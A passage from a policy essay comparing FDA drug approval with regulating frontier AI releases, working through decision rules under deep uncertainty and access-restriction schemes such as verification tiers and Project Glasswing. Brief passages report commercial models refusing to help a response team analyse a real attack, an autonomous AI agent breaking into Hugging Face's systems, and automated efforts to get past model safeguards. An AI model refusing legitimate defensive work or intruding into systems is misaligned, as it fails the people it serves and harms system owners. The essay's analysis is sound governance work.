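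FDA staff were divided. The statistics office opposed any approval because Biogen had designed the trials to test the drug's effect on decline, not on amyloid. Three senior directors favoured accelerated approval, citing the need for a treatment, and two other reviewers would have granted ordinary approval.

The statisticians had a strong case, because the trials that were supposed to support the surrogate were evidence against relying on it. Heidebrink and Paulson point out that the drug removed a similar amount of amyloid in both trials, but patients did better in only one.

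The FDA had also worked unusually closely with Biogen. HHS OIG found records of five meetings between July 2019 and July 2020, while congressional investigators counted at least 40. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year. Several large hospital systems declined to offer the drug, and in April 2022 Medicare limited coverage to patients in clinical trials. Biogen stopped selling it in 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial, so that trial will not show whether the drug worked.

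The evidence for the surrogate has since improved. In a large trial, lecanemab, which also removes amyloid, slowed decline by 27%. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in January 2023 and ordinary approval that July. The FDA may have been right that removing amyloid can help somewhat, but that doesn't justify its decision on aducanumab, for which it chose a new measure of success after seeing the data.

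Makena and aducanumab were unusual. The inspector general examined 24 accelerated approvals, ten of them chosen because of complaints, and found comparable problems in only one other, Exondys 51, a muscular dystrophy drug that barely raised the missing protein. But the FDA later approved three similar drugs on the same surrogate. A reviewer of one saw no clear evidence that it met the standard but felt bound by the earlier decisions.

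The HHS inspector general recommended that the FDA define when its internal council on accelerated approval must advise on a drug. The FDA disagreed and had not adopted the recommendation when the inspector general closed it on 18 May 2026.

AI regulators could copy two safeguards from this history fairly directly. One is to fix the measure of success before anyone sees the results. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that would have meant agreeing beforehand on how to score cheating. METR did have a standard method and published the alternatives beside it, which is better practice than the FDA's in 2021. The other safeguard is to state that releasing one model sets no precedent for the next. Otherwise, a developer can point to a slightly weaker model that the regulator allowed.

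### How many false approvals to tolerate

Both cases were false approvals, or at least unproven ones. A regulator could have fewer of them by demanding stronger evidence, but would then reject more drugs that work. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculate where to draw the line by minimising the expected cost of both mistakes. In simplified form:

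expected cost = P(useless) × α × A + P(works) × β × R

Here α is the chance that a useless drug passes the trial, and β is the chance that a working drug fails it. A is the harm from approving a useless drug, and R is the harm from rejecting one that works. For a trial of a given size, lowering α raises β. The usual α is 2.5% for all diseases.

To see how the costs change the answer, suppose a drug is as likely to work as not, and a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a working drug at the usual α. If the test results follow a bell curve, the best pass mark, in standard errors, is

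c = d/2 + ln(A/R)/d

where d is the average result for a working drug, which is 2.8 in such a trial. The chance that a useless drug scores above c is α.

| Costs of the two mistakes | Best α (useless drug passes) | Resulting β (working drug fails) |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a useless drug is ten times worse | 1.3% | 28% |
| Both are equally bad | 8% | 8% |
| Rejecting a working drug is ten times worse | 28% | 1.3% |

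By the same formula, the usual 2.5% makes sense if approving a useless drug is about five times as bad as rejecting a working one. That ratio may be reasonable for a mild illness, but it is hard to defend for a disease that kills most patients within a year or so, because those patients have little to lose from a drug that does nothing.

Montazerhodjat and Lo based their estimates of harm on US data on the burden of disease. A 2015 draft of their paper put the best α at 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which was terminal and had no existing therapy. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, their figure was 1.2%, according to FEE, a free-market foundation. By these figures, the standard rule was far too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lax for prostate cancer.

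FEE thinks the analysis still underestimates the harm caution does, because expensive trials also discourage companies from developing drugs. The opposite objection is that at 27.9%, more than a quarter of useless drugs would pass. They would have to be removed later, which can take a long time, as it did with Makena.

The FDA has drafted guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine trial results with what researchers knew beforehand. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) approves of the guidance treating this prior knowledge as information from before the study rather than as subjective belief. METR reasoned similarly, though without using Bayes' formula, when it weighed the unstable scores for GPT-5.6 Sol against the long-term trend.

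For AI, as for drugs, the evidence a regulator demands should depend on how much harm each mistake would do. The calculation is harder to apply to AI, though. Health researchers have measured the harm pancreatic cancer does to people, but nobody has a comparable figure for an AI-assisted attack, or an agreed probability that a given model would enable one. If the assumed catastrophe is large enough, using the formula would mean blocking nearly every model, and a slightly smaller assumed probability can reverse that result.

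### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Regulators use a drug surrogate as a proxy for benefit but a capability score as a proxy for hazard, so caution favours the low estimate for a drug and the high estimate for an AI model. Given estimates of tumour shrinkage of 5% and 50%, a cautious drug regulator acts on the 5%. Given estimates of a model's time horizon of 11 and 270 hours, a cautious AI regulator acts on the 270. An inflated surrogate result can lead regulators to approve a useless drug, while an inflated capability score can lead them to keep a harmless AI model off the market.

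Evidence about AI models also arrives in a different order from evidence about drugs. Kaltenboeck and colleagues observe that a drug's side effects often become clear sooner than its benefits, particularly when the benefits are modest. Customers notice within days that a frontier model writes good code, but the harm might come months later, from one user in ten million, and leave no trace of the model's role. A regulator who waits for experience to accumulate will therefore tend to see a model's benefits before its harms.

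A drug also stays the same after approval. The molecule that doctors prescribed in 2011 was the one that failed in 2019. AI models change much faster. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 about two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and a developer can alter a hosted model's safeguards in an afternoon. By the end of even a two-year confirmatory study, few people would still be using the model it tested. Validating the test across many releases would make more sense than confirming each product. Regulators could then use evidence on earlier models to judge each new one, as they do with blood-pressure drugs.

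Consent is a deeper difference. The 27.9% is justified because someone dying of pancreatic cancer can weigh a doubtful drug against the disease, and bears both risks. If an attacker uses an AI model to encrypt a hospital's records, the patients never agreed to that risk and may never have used the model. Medicine occasionally harms people who didn't consent too, as when overuse of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria that infect others. The argument for leniency towards desperate patients supports giving a model early to defenders who need it, but not releasing it to everyone.

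Finally, nobody can run a randomised trial of a rare catastrophe. The Makena trial worked because premature birth is common and investigators could compare hundreds of women with hundreds of others. Regulators cannot compare a world with an AI model to one without it. A clean record is also weak evidence of safety. If 30 releases pass without a disaster, the upper 95% confidence limit on the chance of one per release is still nearly 10%. Averages can hide extreme results, as with cancer drugs, where three of 90 approvals produced most of the gain. For AI, the extremes that matter are losses, and a long run of harmless releases might not include one.

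Researchers can still randomise some of the steps that lead to harm. They can test novices with and without a model, and measure how often teams with and without it break into a mock hospital network. These results are closer to actual harm than a benchmark score is, though they don't measure it directly. A regulator could require a developer to have such a study under way before release, since drug companies finished their trials sooner when they had begun them before approval.

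### Should there be an FDA for AI?

Some people conclude that governments should create an agency that must approve frontier models before release. *Certified Safe* (2024) advocates "earnest consideration" of such a regime to protect national security and individual rights. *Safe before sale* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, drew on the FDA's oversight of medical devices. It favoured requiring approval at set points in a model's life, making the developer show that the model is safe, and monitoring the model afterwards. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval.

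The strongest reason for an agency is access to evidence. The FDA can refuse a drug until the company hands over its trial data, so companies run the trials. METR, by contrast, saw GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. An agency could also keep specialists who review one model after another. Governments have some experience to build on. *Certified Safe* notes that the FDA had already authorised more than 800 medical devices that use AI.

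Unlike those devices, which each had a stated medical purpose, a frontier model has no particular purpose. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist known for a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell raise this objection among others in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They doubt that anyone can clearly define the regulated product when developers, firms that build on the model, and users all change it. They also point to deep uncertainty about the harms and risks that can spread from one place to another. An approval system depends on experiments that can settle whether a product is acceptable, and those experiments are immature for frontier models.

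FEE, which opposes strict drug approval, argues that costly trials stop companies from developing drugs. If it is right, costly evaluations could also stop companies from developing AI, and small developers would be affected first. The aducanumab affair suggests that a regulator working closely with a company on a hard technical question may start to share the company's hopes. This could also happen in AI, where only a handful of companies understand frontier models well.

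Carpenter and Ezell object to simplistic copying of drug approval, but they do not rule out approval for AI. They expect better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation to remove some of the obstacles. *Certified Safe* also calls for groundwork before approval rules apply to frontier models. Whether governments can safely wait for that work is still in dispute. An agency that could refuse a model but had no trusted test would decide much as the FDA did on Exondys 51, with officials reading the same thin evidence differently and the most senior of them making the decision. The agency might still be useful if it first used its power to obtain the missing evidence, because a developer that needs approval has a reason to supply it.

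## Rules for deciding without agreed probabilities

Officials who read the same thin evidence differently still have to reach one decision about a model. Decision theory has several rules for choosing without agreed probabilities. The rules often lead to different choices, and each makes assumptions that a regulator should know before relying on it.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

A life insurer can set a price for covering a 40-year-old because it knows what share of such customers die each year, even though it doesn't know whether a particular one will. Economists call this risk. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished it from uncertainty, in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them.

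Deep uncertainty is a broader idea. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) use the term in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study, for cases where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the system works, how probable its uncertain parts are, or how to value the outcomes. Later definitions are similar, though *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems*, which draws on Lempert's group and on Walker and colleagues, adds disagreement about the system's boundaries.

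Experts can disagree in all three ways about a model like GPT-5.6 Sol. They may differ on how a long time horizon leads to harm, how likely the true horizon is to be long, and how much harm would justify keeping a useful product from hospitals. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that neither technologists nor policymakers can reliably predict what AI systems will be able to do or what damage they will cause.

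*Dark Speculation* (2025) describes a harder problem, "radical uncertainty", in which people cannot imagine all the relevant events. Decision rules do not solve it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) points out that decision theory deals with "known unknowns", so the decision-maker must first list the possible states of the world. If a regulator leaves a kind of harm off that list, no rule will take it into account.

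### An invented decision

Suppose a regulator has four options for a model whose true capability may be low, medium or high. The figures below are net benefits to society, in arbitrary units, compared with keeping the model off the market. They are invented to illustrate how the rules work, so they are no guide to which option suits a real model.

| Option | Low capability | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
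| Release with continued evaluation | 10 | 2 | −40 |
| Conditional licence | 8 | 4 | −15 |
| Restricted access | 4 | 3 | −3 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If capability is low, the model is nearly harmless and wide release does the most good. If capability is high, attackers do great damage with a released model. Licence conditions prevent more than half of that damage, and giving access only to selected users prevents most of it.

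Decision theorists agree that the first step is to discard dominated options. One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. For example, the ordinary licence would dominate a licence that added pointless paperwork and yielded 7, 3 and −15. None of the four options in the table is dominated.

The sources do not agree on how to choose among undominated actions. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) calls this choice the fundamentally hard part of deciding under uncertainty. According to Dominitz and Manski, decision theory does not treat any of the main rules as more intelligent than the others. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the choice of a decision method for deploying AI models as an unsolved question. Sunstein, a legal scholar who has worked on the subject for many years, describes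 the conclusion of *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) as a "mildly desperate" request for help, especially from decision theorists.

### Expected value

To calculate an option's expected value, the regulator multiplies each result by the probability of its state and adds up the products. The regulator then picks the option with the highest total. Suppose three experts give different probabilities for low, middle and high capability:

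| Option | Optimist (0.9, 0.08, 0.02) | Moderate (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | Pessimist (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release with continued evaluation | **8.36** | 3.4 | −12.4 |
| Conditional licence | 7.22 | **4.9** | −2.4 |
| Restricted access | 3.78 | 3.1 | **0.9** |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For example, the moderate's figure for release is 0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 × 40 = 3.4. The optimist would release the model, the moderate would license it and the pessimist would restrict it, even though all three accept the same table of benefits.

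The rule assumes the regulator has probabilities worth using. Dominitz and Manski object that there is often little credible basis for choosing them. They use the term "incredible certitude" for strong conclusions that depend on assumptions nobody has good reason to believe.

A regulator with no idea of the probabilities might treat all three states as equally likely, a rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Restricted access then has the highest expected value, 1.33. But the result depends on how the regulator divides up the possibilities. If the regulator splits low capability into three narrower bands with the same benefits, there are five equally likely states, and the total probability of low capability rises from one third to 0.6. The licence now has the highest expected value, 2.6 against 2.4 for restriction, even though the regulator has learned nothing new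 about the model.

### Maximin

Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, needs no probabilities. The regulator finds the worst result of each option and picks the option whose worst result is least bad. In the table the worst results are −40, −15, −3 and 0, so the regulator withholds the model.

The rule judges each option as if the worst state for that option will occur. Attackers do look for the weakest safeguard, which may make this assumption seem reasonable when they are the source of danger, but they cannot choose how capable the model was to begin with.

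Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, calls maximin extremely conservative and illustrates this with sealed envelopes. One contains either 201 or 202 dollars. Another may contain as little as 2 dollars or as much as 500 million. A person who follows maximin takes the first. Under the same rule, the regulator would withhold the model even if releasing it yielded 10,000 instead of 10 in the low case.

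Several writers have nevertheless recommended rules of this kind for AI. An article in Lawfare argues that policymakers can maximise welfare with a maximin strategy when a new technology creates a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe that they cannot quantify. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle, which covers dangers whose probability nobody can estimate, and concludes that it would justify regulating AI without conclusive evidence of an existential threat. Limiting the rule to nontrivial risks keeps regulators from banning everything that could conceivably end in disaster, but it also requires a rough judgement of probability, which maximin was supposed to avoid.

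Maximin does not always lead to a ban. If selected defenders used the model to prevent more harm than it caused, restricted access might yield 1 instead of −3 in the high case. The worst result of restricted access would then be better than the worst result of withholding the model, so a regulator following maximin would choose restricted access.

Weak forms of precaution may be compatible with support for innovation. In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, Kaivanto (2025) notes that rival interest groups advocate these two principles for AI. Kaivanto's decision-theoretic framework reconciles the weak forms of both principles and gives a formal basis for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under supervision.

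### Hurwicz's rule

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between looking only at the worst result and looking only at the best. The regulator chooses a weight, *a*, between 0 and 1 and gives each option a score:

score = (1 − a) × best result + a × worst result

Release scores 10 − 50a, the licence 8 − 23a, restriction 4 − 7a and withholding 0. Release has the highest score when *a* is below about 0.07, the licence from there to 0.25, restriction from 0.25 to about 0.57, and withholding above that. When the weight *a* is 1, the rule is the same as maximin.

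The rule makes a regulator's caution explicit, but no experiment on the model can show what the weight should be, because the weight reflects the regulator's attitude. A weight of 0.2 gives the worst case the same importance whether its probability is one in three or one in a billion. The rule also leaves out every result between the best and the worst. Release would keep the same score even if its result in the middle case fell from 2 to −39.

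### Minimax regret

Regret is the difference between what an option yields in a given state and what the best option for that state would have yielded. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage suggested choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. He thought Wald's rule was too pessimistic because it considered only worst-case states.

The best results in the table are 10, 4 and 0. Subtracting each option's results from these gives:

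| Option | Regret if low | Regret if middle | Regret if high | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release with continued evaluation | 0 | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| Conditional licence | 2 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Restricted access | 6 | 1 | 3 | **6** |
| Withholding | 10 | 4 | 0 | 10 |

The regulator restricts access. Withholding the model is safe if the high estimate is right, but its regret is 10 if the low estimate is right, because society loses all the model's benefits.

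*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* warns that people sometimes confuse minimax regret with maximin, although the two lead to the same choice only in special cases. They always agree, for example, when the best possible result is the same in every state. One attraction of minimax regret is that unavoidable losses do not affect it. Suppose low capability also meant a loss of 50 that no decision about this model could avoid, because defenders everywhere would wait longer for good security tools. Every figure in the low column would fall by 50, and a regulator following maximin would switch from withholding the model to releasing it, although the differences between the options had not changed. A regulator following minimax regret would still restrict access.

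The main objection is that the choice can depend on an option nobody would take. Suppose an official adds a fifth option, publishing the model's weights, which yields 20, 0 and −1,000. Publishing's largest regret is 1,000, and its expected value is negative under all three experts' probabilities. But the best result in the low case is now 20 instead of 10, so the largest regret rises to 16 for restriction and 20 for withholding, while the licence's stays at 15, and the regulator should now license the model. A developer could therefore propose a reckless option to make the moderate ones look too strict. To prevent that, the regulator would have to settle the list of serious options before calculating anything.

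*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) applies minimax regret to AI policy. In Gan's model, a laboratory divides its computing power between making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. A regulator has to fix the shares before knowing how well safety research works. For each of 13 possibilities, Gan compares the probability of catastrophe under a fixed rule with the lowest probability a fully informed regulator could achieve by choosing from the same list of rules. Gan then looks for the rule whose largest gap across the 13 possibilities is smallest.

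In one version, the largest regret was 5.9 percentage points. Knowing whether safety research also makes AI more capable would reduce that regret to zero, while knowing whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it at all. A regulator can use such a calculation to decide which question to investigate first.

Gan also warns that a rule not included in the comparison might do better than those that were, so the true regret could be larger, and that a rule with small regret can still leave a large risk. If the danger continued after AI reached its highest level in the model, the same rule would leave a 99.25% probability of catastrophe. These figures come from an assumed scenario in which the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and are not forecasts.

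### Maxmin expected utility

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out a rule for people who have several sets of probabilities and cannot choose between them. The regulator calculates each option's expected value under every set and picks the option whose lowest value is highest. With the three experts' probabilities, the lowest values are −12.4 for release, −2.4 for the licence, 0.9 for restriction and 0 for withholding, so the regulator restricts access.

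This rule explains a common preference. Suppose one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain this, because if red had less than a one-half chance, black would have more. But a person who judges each bet by its least favourable mixture will prefer the first urn for both colours.

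The regulator has to decide which sets of probabilities to take seriously, and that choice may determine the outcome. Without the pessimist, the lowest figures become 3.4 for release, 4.9 for the licence and 3.1 for restriction, so the regulator grants a licence. If a fourth expert gives a 60% chance that capability is high and a 20% chance to each of the other two levels, restriction's lowest figure falls to −0.4 and the regulator withholds the model. Adding more optimists has no effect because only the lowest figure for each option counts, so a developer would gain more by getting a pessimist disqualified than by recruiting supporters.

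The rule can also prevent a decision-maker from learning. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests a software agent that plans for the worst case over ranges of probabilities. The agent chooses between two levers. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism picks new values at every step. The agent chooses the second lever because its lower limit is higher, and it keeps choosing it even if the first repeatedly pays more.

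That is sensible if the mechanism might be an opponent who makes the first lever look attractive and then lowers its payout, but it would be a poor policy for a regulator with evidence from reliable tests. The same paper describes another setting in which the agent does learn, so the fault is avoidable. To avoid it, the regulator has to let new evidence rule out some of the probabilities.

### Robust decision making

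These rules all take the table of benefits as given, but under deep uncertainty the parties may dispute that too. Robust decision making, which Lempert and colleagues set out in 2003, is a procedure for examining many assumptions at once to find a strategy that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

An AI regulator could apply it as follows:

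1. List the options, the uncertainties outside the regulator's control, the ways in which capability might lead to harm, and the measures of success that different parties care about.
2. Use a computer to combine these into hundreds or even millions of possible futures, and calculate how each option does in each one.
3. Pick an option that does reasonably well in most of them, then search for the futures in which it fails.
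4. Change the option to deal with those failures, and test it again.

Lempert and colleagues tried the method on global sustainable development over the twenty-first century, with RAND experts standing in for the opposing sides. They found that no fixed strategy was robust. They settled on Safety Valve, an adaptive strategy that changed as new information arrived, and then looked for the futures in which it did worst.

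The invented table allows a small version of this search. The licence's result of −15 in the high case assumes that its conditions prevent much of the harm, but attackers might get around them. With the moderate expert's probabilities, the licence still has the highest expected value as long as its loss in the high case is less than 30. With minimax regret, it beats restriction only if that loss is less than 6. The two sides might therefore learn more by testing the safeguards than by arguing further about how capable the model is.

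*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends robust decision making to governments deciding what they need to be able to do in an AI emergency. It suggests prioritizing abilities that would be valuable in many futures or would protect cheaply against the most severe ones, and revisiting plans when conditions reach signposts that governments agreed in advance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises governments to prepare for a range of futures instead of looking for one accurate forecast. It argues that plans for difficult scenarios often work well in easier ones.

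That argument is stronger for preparing for an attack than for deciding whether to allow a model's release. A government that trains an emergency team for a severe attack can also use it in a mild one, but a regulator that withholds a model because it might be highly capable gains nothing if the model turns out to be harmless.

Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, hopes that such methods can repair the conversation between experts, decision-makers and the public. They may help, because people who disagree about probabilities can still agree that a licence fails when its safeguards do. But somebody has to choose which futures to consider and decide what counts as doing reasonably well. Because the method compares each strategy with the alternatives, adding an option can change the result, as it can with minimax regret. The work also takes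 time, and Executive Order 14409 allows at most 30 days for review. A regulator would probably need to build the computer model beforehand and add the new test results when they arrive.

### Info-gap analysis

Info-gap analysis starts from the regulator's best estimate and asks how wrong it could be before an option stopped giving an acceptable result. Ben-Haim (2010), the engineer who developed the method, describes it as useful when people don't know how large their errors might be. The regulator sets the lowest acceptable result, *r*, and imagines a series of widening ranges around the estimate. If U(α) is the range of possibilities within a distance α of the estimate, then:

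robustness of an option = the largest α for which its result is at least r everywhere in U(α)

The regulator picks the option with the greatest robustness.

Suppose the best estimate is the moderate expert's, with a 10% chance of high capability. This estimate may put too much probability on the low case and too little on the high one, with the middle case fixed at 20%. Moving one percentage point from low to high reduces the expected value of release by 0.5, of the licence by 0.23 and of restriction by 0.07. The table gives the largest error, in percentage points, that each option can tolerate.

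| Lowest acceptable expected value | Release | Licence | Restriction | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 21 | 44 | Any error |
| 2 | 3 | 13 | **16** | Never acceptable |
| 3 | 1 | **8** | 1 | Never acceptable |

A regulator who only has to avoid a net loss should withhold the model, one who needs a benefit of at least 2 should restrict it, and one who needs at least 3 should license it. In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, Ben-Haim (2012) sees this dependence on need as a general feature of choices between a familiar option and a more promising but less certain one. A society that can manage without the innovation has less reason to gamble on it. A regulator can also use the method in reverse, to find the smallest error that would make an unexpectedly good result possible. This can help in choosing between two options that are about equally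 robust.

The mathematician Sniedovich makes two criticisms of info-gap analysis. The first is that it is not new. Sniedovich (2007) proves that its standard model is a special case of maximin, in which the decision-maker chooses an option and a size of error, then assumes the worst possibility within that error.

The second criticism is more serious for a regulator. The analysis works outwards from the estimate, which may be far from the truth under severe uncertainty. In the example, the licence is the most robust option for a requirement of 3 because it can tolerate an error of eight points. Its score would be the same whether the estimate could be wrong by ten points or by seventy. The pessimist's figure of 40% is 30 points from the estimate, outside the range the analysis examines. Sniedovich (2012) compares info-gap's robustness with a "radius of stability", which measures how far conditions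 can move from one point before something goes wrong.

A different starting estimate can also change the choice. Sniedovich (2007) gives an example with two investments and a required value of 10. If the estimated values are 16 and 14, the most robust plan puts 60% of the money into the first investment. If both are 20, the most robust plan splits the money equally and is almost twice as robust. Under severe uncertainty, an investor has no good reason to trust one pair of estimates over the other.

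Ben-Haim (2010) replies that the ranges usually expand without limit, so the analysis isn't confined to values near the estimate. Maximin also needs a known worst case, while info-gap analysis needs only a lowest acceptable result. When both methods can be used, they may still recommend different options, because the option with the best worst-case result may fall below that minimum. Ben-Haim (2012) adds that low robustness is useful information, since it means confidence is justified only close to the estimate. In some conditions, the most robust option is also the most likely to succeed, even though nobody knows the probability of success.

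Ben-Haim and Sniedovich disagree less than their tone suggests. Ben-Haim accepts that an outsider can always describe an info-gap choice as a maximin choice by assuming a suitable limit on the error. Sniedovich's point about distance still matters if a regulator looks only at which option ranked first. Other researchers have also been critical. On the web page *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making*, Sniedovich quotes a 2013 paper by Keith Hayes and colleagues, who wanted to keep ad hoc methods from cluttering the discussion of uncertainty. A regulator who uses info-gap analysis should publish the size of the tolerable error beside the range of expert opinion. It would be misleading to call the licence robust if it can tolerate an error of eight points and the experts are 38 points apart.

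### The case for stating probabilities anyway

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief that people should update as evidence arrives, think a regulator should state them even when the evidence is poor. One reason is that the decision implies something about them in any case. If the middle case has a probability of 20%, the best option by expected value depends on the probability of high capability:

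| Probability of high capability | Best option |
|---|---|
| Below about 4% | Release with continued evaluation |
| About 4% to 21% | Conditional licence |
| About 21% to 54% | Restricted access |
| Above about 54% | Withholding |

An official who accepts the benefits in the first table and restricts the model is acting as if the probability of high capability were between 21% and 54%. If the official states this range, others can challenge it. They can also notice if the same official acts as if the probability were 3% for a similar model from another company. A traditional argument for such consistency is that a person whose betting odds violate the rules of probability can be led to accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

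The table also shows how much agreement the regulator needs. Experts who put the probability at 6% and 20% disagree by a factor of more than three, but both should recommend a licence. A regulator considering whether to wait for another test also needs a stated probability to calculate the expected value of information.

When the experts disagree more widely, a Bayesian can average their opinions. Giving the optimist, the moderate and the pessimist equal weight produces expected values of −0.2 for release, 3.2 for the licence, 2.6 for restriction and 0 for withholding, so the regulator licenses the model. Under maxmin expected utility, the same three opinions led to restriction because the pessimist's figures alone determined the choice.

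Dominitz and Manski's objection also applies to the weights. Nobody has measured how much weight each expert deserves, and an average of three guesses may look more precise than it is. A regulator can partly answer this by testing how much the weights matter. If the optimist and the moderate share the remaining weight equally, the licence remains the best option until the pessimist has about 44% of the weight. Officials who disagree about the exact weights may still agree on whether the pessimist should get more or less than 44%. If they can't, they will have to choose a more cautious rule openly or look for evidence about why the pessimist expects high capability.

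## Restricting who may use the model

Minimax regret and maxmin expected utility both led to restricted access in the hypothetical decision. In practice, restricting access works only if someone can tell defenders from attackers and defenders can use the model before attackers get something similar. The regulator can then rely on a rougher estimate of the model's capability, but it has to know a good deal about the model's users.

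### Ways to restrict access

A developer can vet users individually. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program does this for security professionals, whose work the company's safeguards would otherwise often block. As of December 2026, the program has three tiers.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
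| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 |

All applicants must prove their identity and describe their work. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access must also show evidence that it does this kind of work, such as a recognised accreditation, and attest to background checks and tight control of its devices. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. Anthropic generally records what approved users do so that it can look for misuse, and it can withdraw access if it finds any. The program also limits how long an account's digital keys stay valid, because an attacker might steal an approved account.

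A developer can also offer the public a version of a model with safeguards and offer vetted users a version with some of them removed. This requires filters that can distinguish a request to fix a flaw from a request to exploit it, although both may begin with the same question. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes classifiers that check the model's text as the model writes it. If they detect a likely violation in a high-risk case, a larger model can review the conversation before the user sees the answer. OpenAI used more than 700,000 chip-hours on automated attempts to get past its safeguards, and still expected the safeguards to block some legitimate work.

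Such mistakes can hurt defenders when they most need help. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes how Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, responded in July 2026 after an autonomous AI agent broke into its systems. The response team asked commercial models to analyse the attack, but they refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the job with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines.

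The most restrictive arrangement gives users a model's results without letting them prompt it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a tool that scans a customer's own code with the company's most capable model and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer cannot ask for an exploit. This suits routine scanning but is of little use to a researcher with an unusual question.

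*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes sorting all AI systems into three tiers, for learning, exploration and frontier work. A system's tier depends on the most worrying of four factors: its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in and its intended use. If the developer has not yet shown that a system is safe, the system gets the narrowest access its tier allows or moves up a tier until the developer provides the evidence. This rule would give a regulator a default for a model like GPT-5.6 Sol while estimates of its capabilities remain unsettled. Like maximin, the approach is cautious, since one alarming result outweighs any number of reassuring ones.

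### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious ones. One of them, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it.

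Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. They were to find and fix flaws before attackers got models with similar skills.

Finding flaws was much faster than fixing them. On 22 May, Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. But maintainers of open-source projects had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic had probably missed some patches. Still, a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to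 slow down because they needed more time.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. It also says that Anthropic had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either.

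A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. When a user asks Fable 5 about certain topics, such as hacking, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes affect harmless requests. Anthropic first gave Mythos 5, which has some of the safeguards removed, to Glasswing participants.

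Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. A regulator would have had seven days to check what had changed since the 2 June statement.

An export-control order soon forced Anthropic to suspend both models. The company has since restored Fable 5 and adjusted the biology safeguards to block fewer harmless requests, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2* page. In October it announced that Glasswing members would move to the Specialized Access tier.

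### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

On 26 June 2026, at the US government's request, OpenAI opened its GPT-5.6 models, including Sol, to a small group of partners instead of the public. It told the government who the partners were. Quartz put their number at roughly 20. TechSpot (2026), citing The Information, reported that the administration would approve customers case by case.

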